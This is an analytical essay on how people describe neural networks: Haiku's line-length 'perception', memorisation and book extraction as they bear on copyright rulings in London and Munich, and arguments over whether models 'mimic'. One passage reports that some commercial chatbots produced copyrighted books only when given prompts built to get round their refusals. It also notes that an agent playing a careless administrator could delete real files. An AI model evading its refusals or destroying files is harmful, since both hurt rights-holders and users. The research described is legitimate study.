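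Place cells and Haiku's features both cover a continuous quantity with overlapping ranges, but this likeness is an odd argument for calling the task perceptual. According to *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, the neuroscientist John O'Keefe worked to show that place cells were not simple perceptual responses. He and Andrew Speakman took away the cues that rats were using to orient themselves, and the cells kept their map of the maze, which matched the arm the rats then chose. The comparison therefore supports "keeps track of its position" better than "perceives". *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* adds that place cells depend on cues from the animal's own movement. Perhaps the closest thing in Haiku to those cues is its running total of token lengths. The comparison is imperfect, because a rat can bump into a wall but nothing in the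 text marks the margin, and because a feature is a pattern that an analysis program extracted, not a cell.

The researchers also draw a comparison with visual illusions, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. They noticed that some of the heads involved in counting also respond to the characters @@. These characters are a separator in programmers' records of changes to a file, where it can make sense to count from somewhere other than the line break. When the researchers put @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length, the heads split their attention weight between @@ and the line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the break properly.

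Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the few that disrupted it badly mostly looked like code or separators. The effect also appeared when they asked Haiku outright which of two texts was shorter. They suggest that Haiku misapplies a habit that works for code. They do not claim that these errors are directly analogous to human illusions, but the errors are at least systematic in the way Burge expects of a perceiver.

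### Perception, arithmetic or estimation

The paper says that language models can "perceive visual properties of text" and that their first layers are responsible for "seeing" the input. This description has been useful because people who study perception expect context to distort judgements of length, so they naturally look for illusions. Someone who thought of Haiku as simply counting would have had no reason to suspect that "@@" could distort the count.

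The mechanism in the study measures line length in characters, not printed width, so it is wrong to infer that Haiku has something like an image of the page. A reader who made that inference might expect Haiku to notice that forty capital Ws take up more room in most fonts than forty small i's. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Research Shows How LLMs Perceive Text* describes such models as forming patterns "resembling the spatial awareness that humans use" to keep track of where they are in physical space, but the experiments did not involve physical space.

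Commenters criticised the wording in a Hacker News discussion titled *When models manipulate manifolds* (vinhnx, 2025). One, omnicognate, complained that the talk of vision and illusions made it tedious to work out what the researchers had done, since this was "clearly a counting task". Another replied that it wasn't strictly counting, because tokens vary in length and the model isn't given their lengths. Omnicognate granted that the model has to work out what to count, but could not see how that made the task visual or spatial. A third commenter objected to calling such research "biology", since nobody speaks of "car biology" when they analyse an engine.

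Omnicognate is right about "visual", and later work has strengthened the point. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked a larger Llama model for sentences with a set number of words, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three attention heads responded more strongly as the last word approached. The same heads were active near the end of DNA sequences, tweets and table cells, and they compared position with length using the same geometry as Haiku. Ten words have no particular length on a page, so the common element in these tasks is tracking how much is left.

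The reply to omnicognate also has some force, because Haiku recovers a property of the text that its input does not state, and this is a fair part of what people mean by perceiving. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses "perception" in only this sense. It treats "text perception" as a separate ability of AI systems, which take in text directly as tokens, while humans have to use sight or touch.

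The same facts can also be described as arithmetic on vectors, in which the model adds, rotates and compares lists of numbers. This description is the best one for anyone who wants to change what the model does. It implies that replacing the vector for 42 with the vector for a smaller count should make Haiku act as if it had more room left on the line. After Gurnee and colleagues found one head that compares the count with the line width, it also let them predict that there must be others, because a single head could not produce the curved output they saw.

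But the word "arithmetic" may lead a reader to infer that the count is exact and that adding two characters to a line can only change it by two. The sums are exact, but their inputs come from rough rules about tokens, which @@ can disrupt. The description also doesn't help a reader tell which models can do the task, since they all do sums. T-Tech found that the largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia-410m, and suspects that the formatting of their training data explains the difference.

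For most purposes, it is best to say that Haiku *estimates* how much room is left. The line width is hidden, so the model can only infer it from earlier lines. The tokens completely determine the character count, but Haiku estimates that too. This description predicts that a word that fits with no room to spare, like the five-letter word in the example, will cause more mistakes than one that is far too long. It also predicts larger errors when there are few earlier lines to go on. Todd and colleagues found this in Llama, which missed by 32.9 characters on average after only one to three earlier lines.

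"Estimates" can also mislead if readers take it to mean that the model weighs evidence as a statistician would. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether Haiku makes the best use of earlier lines, and did not study how it handles uncertainty in its own count. A simple experiment would be to insert a single 70-character line, such as a web address that can't be split, into a document wrapped at 50 characters. A statistician would treat the long line as an exception and keep breaking lines at 50. If Haiku uses the longest line so far, it will start letting lines run to 70, and if it uses an average of recent lines, it will overshoot for a while and then recover.

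## Whether training data are recorded in the weights

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to estimate line lengths by training on documents that people had wrapped at a fixed width. It could do this without being able to reproduce any of those documents. When people ask whether a network has "recorded" its training data, they usually want to know whether its weights contain the documents themselves.

A record of something is a trace from which people can recover that particular thing, as they can recover a song from a tape. A system can be changed by something without recording it. Suppose a program keeps only the average of the numbers it receives. After 4, 7 and 10, it holds 7. If the last number had been 13, it would hold 8, so the last number affected the result. But nobody can recover the original three numbers from the 7, because 6, 7 and 8 have the same average.

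Each training example changes the weights slightly, and most of these changes blend together. Blending doesn't always destroy an item, though. If a program averages a million 10s and one 4, the result is 10 to four decimal places, so the repeated number can still be read from the average. A network also has many weights instead of one average, so it can keep some examples separate while blending the rest.

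The item also has to come from the weights. A chatbot that repeats a poem the user has just pasted in is copying from its input, and one that continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" can do so without a trace of any particular document in its weights.

### Random labels and predictable words

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs, with labels drawn at random. Standard networks with more than a million weights still learned to give the assigned label for every training photograph. They did no better than guessing on new photographs, because random labels follow no rule that could carry over.

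The networks could return each picture's random label, which nobody can work out from the picture, so the labels must have been in the weights. One of ten equally likely labels takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 take about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. The networks needed only enough information about each photograph to tell it from the others, so the experiment doesn't show that they recorded the photographs, and it gives no reason to think that anyone could recover a photograph from its label.

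A language model learns to predict the text itself, so it can output a memorised passage whole. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorisation as the model giving an unusually high probability to one particular sequence from its training data. Many sentences could follow the words "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley", but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, gives a far higher probability to the one that opens the first Harry Potter book, and nothing about English explains the difference.

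Small differences in these probabilities add up quickly. If every correct token has probability p, the chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is p⁵⁰:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of 50 in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.87 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

A model that gave each correct token a 50% chance would therefore almost never reproduce the passage, even over many attempts, so Lemley and Cooper can treat one exact reproduction in 1,000 attempts as strong evidence of memorisation. Researchers still have to rule out passages that are predictable anyway, such as a standard copyright notice or a list of the months.

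Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely. Each copy of a passage pushes the same probabilities up further, much as the repeated 10 dominates the average. But Lemley and Cooper stress that nobody can yet say in general when a model will memorise something. Estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise run from 0.1% to 10%, and each comes from a particular model, data set and method of extraction.

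### Getting books out

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of various books they could recover from models that anyone can download. They gave a model passages taken at short intervals through a book and calculated the probability that it would continue each one with exactly the words that came next. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book, this probability was above 95% throughout, with 50-token prompts and continuations.

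In a test of this kind, the researchers keep supplying text from the book, so the test shows only that the model can produce each piece when given the one before it. But the model also generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages from a single prompt containing a short snippet of the opening. The copy was 99.2% similar to the original by simple measures. The first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was enough to produce hundreds of pages of that novel almost word for word.

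The way the software picks tokens affected the result. A novel of about 100,000 tokens contains 2,000 stretches of 50 tokens. If each stretch had a 95% chance of being reproduced correctly and the software drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, about 100 stretches would contain an error. The researchers instead used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations and involves no chance, so it produces the same text every time.

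Most of the differences from the book were in formatting and spelling. The researchers compared the output with a British edition from Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks. That edition has "mum" where Llama wrote "mom", perhaps because the training data also included American copies from other sources. Either way, the weights seem to record the novel rather than that particular file, so proving which file a company used would require other evidence.

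The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. Given the opening sentences, the model wrote a different story in a similar voice, but it included the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. So the model had retained some facts about the book, from the novel itself or from reviews, but not its text in any form that the researchers could recover. They found far less of the memorised books in two earlier Meta models of similar size.

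Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their makers add filters and train them to refuse. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four such systems on fourteen books. According to Lemley and Cooper, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced large amounts of copyrighted text without prompts designed to get around refusals, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only with such prompts. In most cases, the output was near-verbatim for at least part of the first chapter before it diverged from the book. Continuing a book with Gemini typically cost less than a dollar. All four models date from 2025, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions about other books or ranking the systems by how well they resist extraction.

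A failed attempt to extract a text proves less than a successful one. Further training on some books can make it possible to extract others from the model's earlier training data, which suggests that the text was already in the weights before anyone could extract it. Lemley and Cooper insist that whether a passage is encoded in the weights doesn't depend on whether anyone has found a prompt that produces it.

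### Bits per weight

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can hold about its training data. To separate what a model remembers about particular examples from what it can work out from general patterns, they trained models on random data. Such data have no patterns, so anything a model predicts better than chance must be in its weights.

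The calculation subtracts the number of bits needed to write down the data using the model from the number needed without it. Suppose a string consists of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Without the model, each token takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so the string takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, each token takes 1 bit and the string takes 64, so the weights supply the other 640 bits.

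As the researchers trained models on more and more random data, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off. They took that level as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per weight across models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached capacity, and then memorised less about individual examples as they began to generalise.

Other experiments have given lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight, from models trained on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and a different family of small models, and got about 0.8 bits. A capacity figure therefore depends on the model, the data and the training. Lemley and Cooper complain that news coverage turned "3.6 bits" into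 a general fact about language models.

At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 31.5 gigabytes, though the true number might be quite different because the model is almost fifty times larger than the largest one in the experiment. A 300-page novel is only about half a megabyte of plain text, less than 0.002% of that capacity, and would fit easily even at 0.8 bits per weight.

### Fitting 220 terabytes into 3.44 gigabytes

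The same reasoning applies to images. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty sued the company behind Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images from text. The training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of about 64,000 to 1. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that there were 2 billion training images. If so, the average image took up 110 kilobytes, and the weights had room for less than 2 bytes (about 14 bits) per image.

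The weights can't have recorded all the pictures, or even most of them, because fourteen bits are far too few to store a picture. Just giving each of 2 billion pictures its own serial number would take 31 bits per picture. The real capacity is probably smaller still, because a weight normally takes up 16 or 32 bits of storage but, in Morris and colleagues' language models, held only 3.6 bits of information about the training data.

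But an average doesn't limit how much of a particular picture is stored. A recognisable version of a photograph might take 50 kilobytes. One per cent of the weights file, about 34 megabytes, could hold nearly 700 of these, and the other 99% could hold general patterns with no trace of any single photograph. Those 700 would be about one picture in three million, so somebody who tested a few thousand at random would probably find none. Researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, as Lemley and Cooper mention. A photograph that appears on thousands of websites is much more likely to be extractable than one that appears once.

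The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG" of the web, meaning that it keeps a compressed version that loses detail. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann amended the comparison to say that some parts of the JPEG are sharp, which fits the arithmetic much better.

### London and Munich

Courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped a central part of its case during the London trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the weights were themselves an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

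Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes her finding that the weights are "altered during training by exposure to Copyright Works" but that the finished model "does not store" any of them. She was right to distinguish being changed by an item from recording it. She relied on Professor Brox's expert report on how training works. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), nobody challenged that evidence.

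Her conclusion that the model stores none of the works is still broader than a general account of training can support. Such an account, like the arithmetic, shows only that the model doesn't store its whole training set. Whether it stores a particular work depends on what happened to that work. But a judge has to decide on the evidence that the parties bring, and since nobody disputed the general evidence, she had little reason to look for exceptions.

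The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's model itself contained reproductions of nine German song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over them. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. ChatGPT reproduced them when someone simply gave a song's title and asked for the words or refrain, and the court found the lyrics too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that GEMA should have to identify the specific data in the model, but the court disagreed.

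The same court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates music, over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges treated the memorised songs in the model as an infringement separate from the copying done for training and from the songs the model generated. They compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original. The court banned outputs that closely imitate the songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*), and Suno must pay damages (Rath 2026, *Klage der Gema*).

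Most of the direct contradiction that The Freelance sees between the Munich and London rulings disappears when we consider the evidence. Someone could consistently believe that OpenAI's model had recorded nine famous lyrics and that Stable Diffusion had recorded none of Getty's photographs. If Getty had shown the London court that Stable Diffusion produced nine of its photographs when prompted with their titles, the judge would have faced a much harder question.

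Differences in the law explain some of the remaining difference between the rulings. The London court had to decide whether the weights were an "infringing copy" under a British statute about imported articles. The Munich court applied the European Union's right of reproduction to OpenAI's model, and the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, notes that the EU's top court has interpreted that right broadly. Getty now argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal accepts that, Getty could win even if no one finds that the weights recorded any photograph.

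A real disagreement about words remains, and Munich has the better argument. In a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, Justice Smith describes the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". That is equally true of the weights that produce the lyrics, but a pattern that determines every next word of a song for anyone who types in its title is a record of the song. This is so even though nobody can point to the weights responsible. A library whose books were scattered page by page through the building would still have the books if a machine could deliver any of them on request.

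The comparison with an MP3 has limits, because an MP3 file plays back the same song every time, while a music model reproduces a few songs and generates any number of others. Readers who take the comparison literally may infer that the model contains every song used in training. The Munich court's finding about OpenAI covers only the nine lyrics.

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and Lemley and Cooper still described the case as under appeal in 2026. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing in the Court of Appeal in 2026. As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have ruled.

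### "Straightforward to extract"

American courts have not decided whether a model can be a copy of a work in its training data. Lemley and Cooper think that courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a copy only if the work is "straightforward to extract", but they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

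They start from the US statute, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, so that people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. The fixed form needn't resemble the work, since a film on a hard disk is stored as 1s and 0s. But the potential to produce a work isn't enough. Microsoft Word contains every letter needed for *Hamlet*, but it doesn't contain the play, because a user would have to type it in. The deciding factor is how much the user has to supply. Morris and colleagues' measurement is similar in that it counts only the information that the weights contribute.

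On this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book and apparently doesn't contain one of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper find the cases in between much harder, such as a passage that comes out once in 1,000 attempts. They picture the model as a huge tree that branches at every token. They ask why, if the branch that produces the passage counts as a copy in the model, the other 999 outputs don't count as copies too, even though most of them match nothing anyone has written.

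The weights hold a weak record of a 50-token training passage if the model generates it with a probability of 0.1%. That is about a trillion times the probability it would have if each correct token had only an even chance, and the training text explains the difference. No particular source explains the wording of a typical output among the other 999 in every 1,000. Lemley and Cooper also point out that 0.1% may be close to the highest probability of any continuation, so a search for the most probable text will often find the passage on the first try. Whether such a record should legally count as a copy is a separate question.

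The test works less well as a definition of recording, because what counts as straightforward depends on the method. Under the test, a better search method could turn a model that contains no copy into one that does, without changing its weights. That may be tolerable in copyright law, where courts have to rely on what the parties can prove. But a diary written in cipher records its author's days even if nobody has broken the cipher. Lemley and Cooper themselves say that memorised text is in the model whether or not anyone can extract it.

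The answer matters a great deal in court. If a model contains a copy of a work, anyone who downloads its weights makes another copy, even if the model never produces the text, though US courts might excuse this as fair use. Stanford Law School's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* adds that plaintiffs could ask for the destruction of infringing copies, which might force a company to retrain its model from scratch. It quotes Lemley as unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for creating one on request.

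Lemley and Cooper complain that metaphors such as "memorisation", "compression" and "storage" have both an everyday meaning and a technical one. A judge who hears a plaintiff say "compression" may think of a ZIP file, from which everything can be recovered. They are more interested in the opposite mistake, made by some legal scholars who observe that a model isn't arranged like a filing cabinet and conclude that nothing is stored in it. That observation rules out only storage in the everyday sense. In their view, it isn't wrong to say that a model merely learns "patterns", but this leaves out how specific some of the patterns are.

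Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. According to Lemley and Cooper, the paper compares extraction to experiments in which software reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. The scan contains information about the image, but a separate program has to infer a recognisable picture from it. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, since the model itself generates the text, and that a properly checked experiment rules out the prompt as the source. The reply succeeds when a model produces a novel from a one-sentence prompt. It is weaker when researchers need thousands of attempts and have to compare the output with the original text to recognise a success, although even then the words come from the model.

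"Record" therefore fits particular items, and a writer who uses it should name the item. Llama 3.1 70B has recorded the first Harry Potter book, and according to the Munich court's findings, OpenAI's model had recorded the lyrics of nine songs. The networks in the 2017 experiment recorded random labels, but nobody has shown that they recorded the accompanying photographs. For *Sandman Slim*, and for nearly all of the 2 billion pictures behind Stable Diffusion, the evidence supports only the claim that the company trained on them and that they influenced the weights. Their creators may still have a legal complaint about the copies that the company made for training, which they can prove without finding the work in the weights.

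## Whether networks mimic what they were trained on

A language model that has recorded a novel can repeat it word for word, but most of what such a model writes matches no particular text. People who say that a model "only mimics" usually have this other output in mind, and they may mean any of three things:

1. Training rewarded the network for resembling its source.
2. The network's output resembles the source.
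3. The process behind the output lacks whatever produced the original.

Saying that a network "only" mimics depends on the claim about the process. An actress who plays a surgeon and a student who trains under one both earn praise for resembling a surgeon, and both may come to sound like one, but the student eventually learns to operate and the actress doesn't. We can't tell from the praise or the resemblance which of them has the skill.

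### What next-token training rewards

A language model's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability q that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln q(next token)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

Suppose a certain phrase in the training text continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text helps to tell which. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 whichever one follows. A model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.611, and no other probabilities do better. In general,

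average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the data's probabilities and q is the model's. H(p) = −Σ p ln p is the data's unpredictability, and D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. For the 50/50 model, H(p) + D(p‖q) = 0.611 + 0.082 = 0.693, and training can remove only the 0.082.

Next-token training rewards resemblance to the text, because the divergence between the model's probabilities and those in the text is zero only if they match. But the formula doesn't take into account how the author or the model arrived at a word. For example, two programs could both complete "37 + 48 =" with "85", one by looking up the answer in a table of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the other by adding the digits and carrying the one. Both would have a loss of zero on every such sum. For 20-digit numbers the table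 would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, so a program that keeps getting new sums right must be doing some arithmetic, though not necessarily by adding digits and carrying.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction problem and a logic problem. Saying that the model got the right answer because it learned to predict text doesn't rule out that it learned some logic to do so. The right answer doesn't prove that it did, since that sentence about Socrates appears in many textbooks.

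The blogger Scott Alexander compares training with evolution in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but somebody solving a maths problem isn't thinking about having children. His example from AI is that Claude decides where to break a line by comparing positions on curves, which nobody could have guessed from the next-token loss. The comparison with evolution supports the claim that a training goal doesn't reveal the process that training produces. Alexander also expects that process to look like a model of the world, "the same as yours", but the comparison doesn't support this, because evolution has often solved one problem in several ways, as it did with the very different eyes of flies and people.

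### When predicting is harder than writing

The word "mimics" may also lead a reader to infer that a network can't do better than the people it copies. Yudkowsky argues against this inference in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, on the grounds that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did.

Suppose a website lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors with the smaller one first. The author multiplies 83 by 97 and writes "8,051 = 83 × 97". To predict what follows "8,051 =", a model has to find the factors. If it can predict only that a two-digit prime comes next, and gives the 21 candidates equal probabilities, its loss is ln 21 ≈ 3.04 (treating the number as one token). A model that can factor 8,051 has a loss of 0. Because the product determines the factors, the data have no unpredictability at this point, and the whole 3.04 is divergence, which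 training works to reduce. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but factoring the product is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on it.

Ordinary text has milder cases in which predicting the text is harder than writing it. A model that has read only the methods section of a paper would have to work out the results, which the scientists copied from their instruments. Predicting a typist's slip would require knowing the typist's habits, even though the typist made it without trying.

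Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post agreed that the task has no ceiling at the human level but objected that little follows from this about real networks. One noted that training text surely includes worked examples of encryption keys, and that a perfect predictor would have to factor them. Nobody should expect a network of realistic size to do that. A loss function determines what training would reward, but a network may be unable to learn it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to refute the argument that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the text, and the prime number example is enough to do so.

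Another commenter defended "imitator" as a practical guide. A user who thinks of the model as an imitator would expect it to probably fail at writing code for an obscure change to a known algorithm, because the internet contains few examples of such code. This is a good use of the word, since anyone can check the prediction.

### Parrots and actors

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. They say that the text is produced without any intention to communicate, and that the system models neither the world nor what its reader is thinking (quoted in Grzankowski and colleagues). Their reason is that the training data never included "sharing thoughts with a listener".

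A network that has only ever received text has had no practice at telling anyone anything. This bears on whether it intends to communicate, but much less on whether it has a model of the world. Keeping track of who is in the library may help a network predict the next line of a detective story, and researchers can look for that information in its activations, however it was trained.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, thinks that the most successful models of 2020, such as GPT-3, worked like complex parrots. After "peanut butter and", they produced "jelly" because people usually write that. To show how such a system could fail, Bender and her colleagues had imagined an octopus that listens in on a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages, and then takes one islander's place. It copes with small talk, but it can't help when the other islander wants to build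 a coconut catapult. Schwitzgebel says that later models have done surprisingly well on tasks that seem as new as the catapult. Developers now also train models with feedback on whether an answer is helpful, safe or correct, which rewards something other than matching human text.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, prefers to compare a chatbot with an actor. He says the model plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, by continuing the conversation as that character would. He illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions. A human host chooses an object before the first question, but a language model can answer every question without having chosen one. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. A user who infers that the model had an object in mind from the start is wrong, and thinking of the model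 as a parrot would not have prevented the mistake. The inference may be right for a newer model that writes its choice into working notes before the game begins.

Role play is a good description of a chatbot's claim that it grew up in Ohio, because it keeps people from concluding that the chatbot had a childhood or is lying. The description misleads if readers infer that the actions have no real effects, as on a stage, because an agent that plays a careless administrator and has access to a company's files will actually delete them.

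### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, base their definition of "mimic" on biology. Birds learn to avoid the wing pattern of the monarch butterfly, which is poisonous. The viceroy butterfly has a similar pattern because birds react to it in the same way. In general, a model, such as the monarch, has an observable feature, S1, that normally indicates some further feature, F. A mimic, such as the viceroy, has a similar observable feature, S2, because a receiver that treats S1 as a sign of F responds to the resemblance.

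| | Viceroy butterfly | Talking toy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | monarch butterfly | a person | people who write text |
| Observable feature | wing pattern | the sound "hello" | fluent sentences |
| What it indicates in the model | poison | an intention to greet | knowledge, feelings |
| Receiver | a bird | a child | the user |

Copying alone isn't mimicry on this definition. Someone who copies another person's route over stepping stones does it to keep their feet dry, and it makes no difference whether anyone is watching. A mimic can also have F itself. Some viceroys may be poisonous to some predators, but they are still mimics if the resemblance explains their pattern better than the poison does.

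Schwitzgebel and Pober use the definition in an argument about consciousness:

1. If something is a mimic, its S2 is not normally enough to infer that it has F.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic features that indicate consciousness in humans.
3. So we can't infer from those features that these systems are conscious.

The conclusion rules out one kind of evidence about whether chatbots have feelings, but it doesn't show that they have none. Researchers could still look for other kinds, just as a biologist who knows that a butterfly is a mimic can still test it for poison.

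Schwitzgebel and Pober support the second premise by asking what a model's answers depend on. A model trained only to match text says that Sacramento is the capital of California, but it would have named another city if everyone had written that, even if the government were still in Sacramento. The same is true of a Norwegian pupil who learned the answer from a textbook, and we readily say that she knows it. Dependence on texts therefore can't distinguish mimicry from learning. Their argument works only if the match with human text explains the model's answer better than any knowledge inside the model does, and experiments on the model's activations could provide evidence against that.

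Next-token training also has no obvious receiver, since the loss would be the same if nobody ever read the output. Schwitzgebel and Pober count users as the receivers because developers build the system for people who will take its text as meaningful. Their definition fits later training better, at least where human raters reward answers that sound warm or concerned, because the raters are receivers whose reactions select the output.

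One reply to the argument, which Schwitzgebel and Pober make themselves, is that the easiest way to look as if you have a feature is sometimes to have it. If the orange pigment that was easiest to produce happened to be poisonous, a butterfly that copied the monarch's colour would end up poisonous too. Likewise, the obvious way to act for years as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. The more a receiver demands, the harder it is to fake the feature. This reply is strong for memory and arithmetic, where we can say what the task requires, but nobody knows of a task that requires feelings.

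Grzankowski and colleagues argue that training can explain away a mental ability only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better. In the Socrates example they don't compete, because a model might learn logic by predicting text. The explanation from training is also uninformative. "It learned to predict tokens" fits any output once we have seen it, whereas "it can work out what other people believe" lets us predict which further tests the model should pass, so failing them would be evidence against it.

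Gilestro, a neurobiologist, objects to conceding a performance and then denying that it is evidence. He calls this the "mimicry trap" and finds it in the treatment of animals and people from disfavoured groups as well as machines. One of his cases is the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing whatever a machine does next as "imitation". It is less damaging to Schwitzgebel and Pober, because they start from known facts about how developers train these systems, while Wheatley's detractors had no comparable facts about her. Schwitzgebel and Pober also say that their argument would lapse for systems trained mainly on success in the world.

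### Proteins, Go and a new algorithm

Some networks have nobody to mimic. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and "predicts" is the right verb. Its training rewarded resemblance to shapes that laboratories had measured, and its predictions do resemble them. But a folding protein is not performing for anyone, and no receiver treats its shape as a sign of something else. The network also doesn't go through the movements of a folding molecule, which does no harm because people want the right shape. A reader told that AlphaFold "mimics known proteins" might infer that it can't help with unknown ones. In a 2020 blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public, its median score was about 92 out of 100.

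DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it play against itself and strengthen whatever led to wins. Schwitzgebel gives AlphaGo as an example of an AI system that isn't a mimic, because it learned by playing against itself, but that reason leaves out the first stage. The first stage makes AlphaGo a better example for language models, which also begin with human material. AlphaGo shows that a network can start by copying and then, under a different reward, go well beyond what it copied.

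The hardest case to reconcile with the claim that networks only mimic what they were trained on dates from October 2026. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether n variables, each either true or false, can be assigned values that meet every condition in a list, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could avoid exponential growth in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that it has been disproved. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm whose number of steps is 2 raised to an exponent that grows more slowly than n. If that exponent were √n, to use a purely illustrative value, 100 variables would take about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. The algorithm also counts the assignments that meet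 every condition.

According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. No training text contained the algorithm. Much of the relevant literature suggested that no such algorithm existed, because computer scientists had for years assumed the hypothesis to prove that other problems were hard. A model that only repeated what such papers usually contain would have written that such an algorithm probably didn't exist.

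The model drew on human work, as any human mathematician does. The paper cites 92 earlier works, and the model presumably learned what a proof is from proofs that people wrote. These are fair reasons to say it mimics, but they apply equally to human mathematicians. The model copied steps that work in a proof, and on 16 October nobody's existing steps made a complete one.

The mimicry argument also has little force here. It says that we can't infer what something is from how it looks, as from orange wings to poison, but a proof can be checked without relying on looks. Anthropic's paper comes with a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step, and a text that merely resembled a proof would fail the check. The check doesn't show whether the model *understood* what it proved. The commenter who expected an imitator to fail at obscure changes to known algorithms made a sensible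 guess about the models of 2023, but it would be a bad guess about current ones.

### "I felt a thrill"

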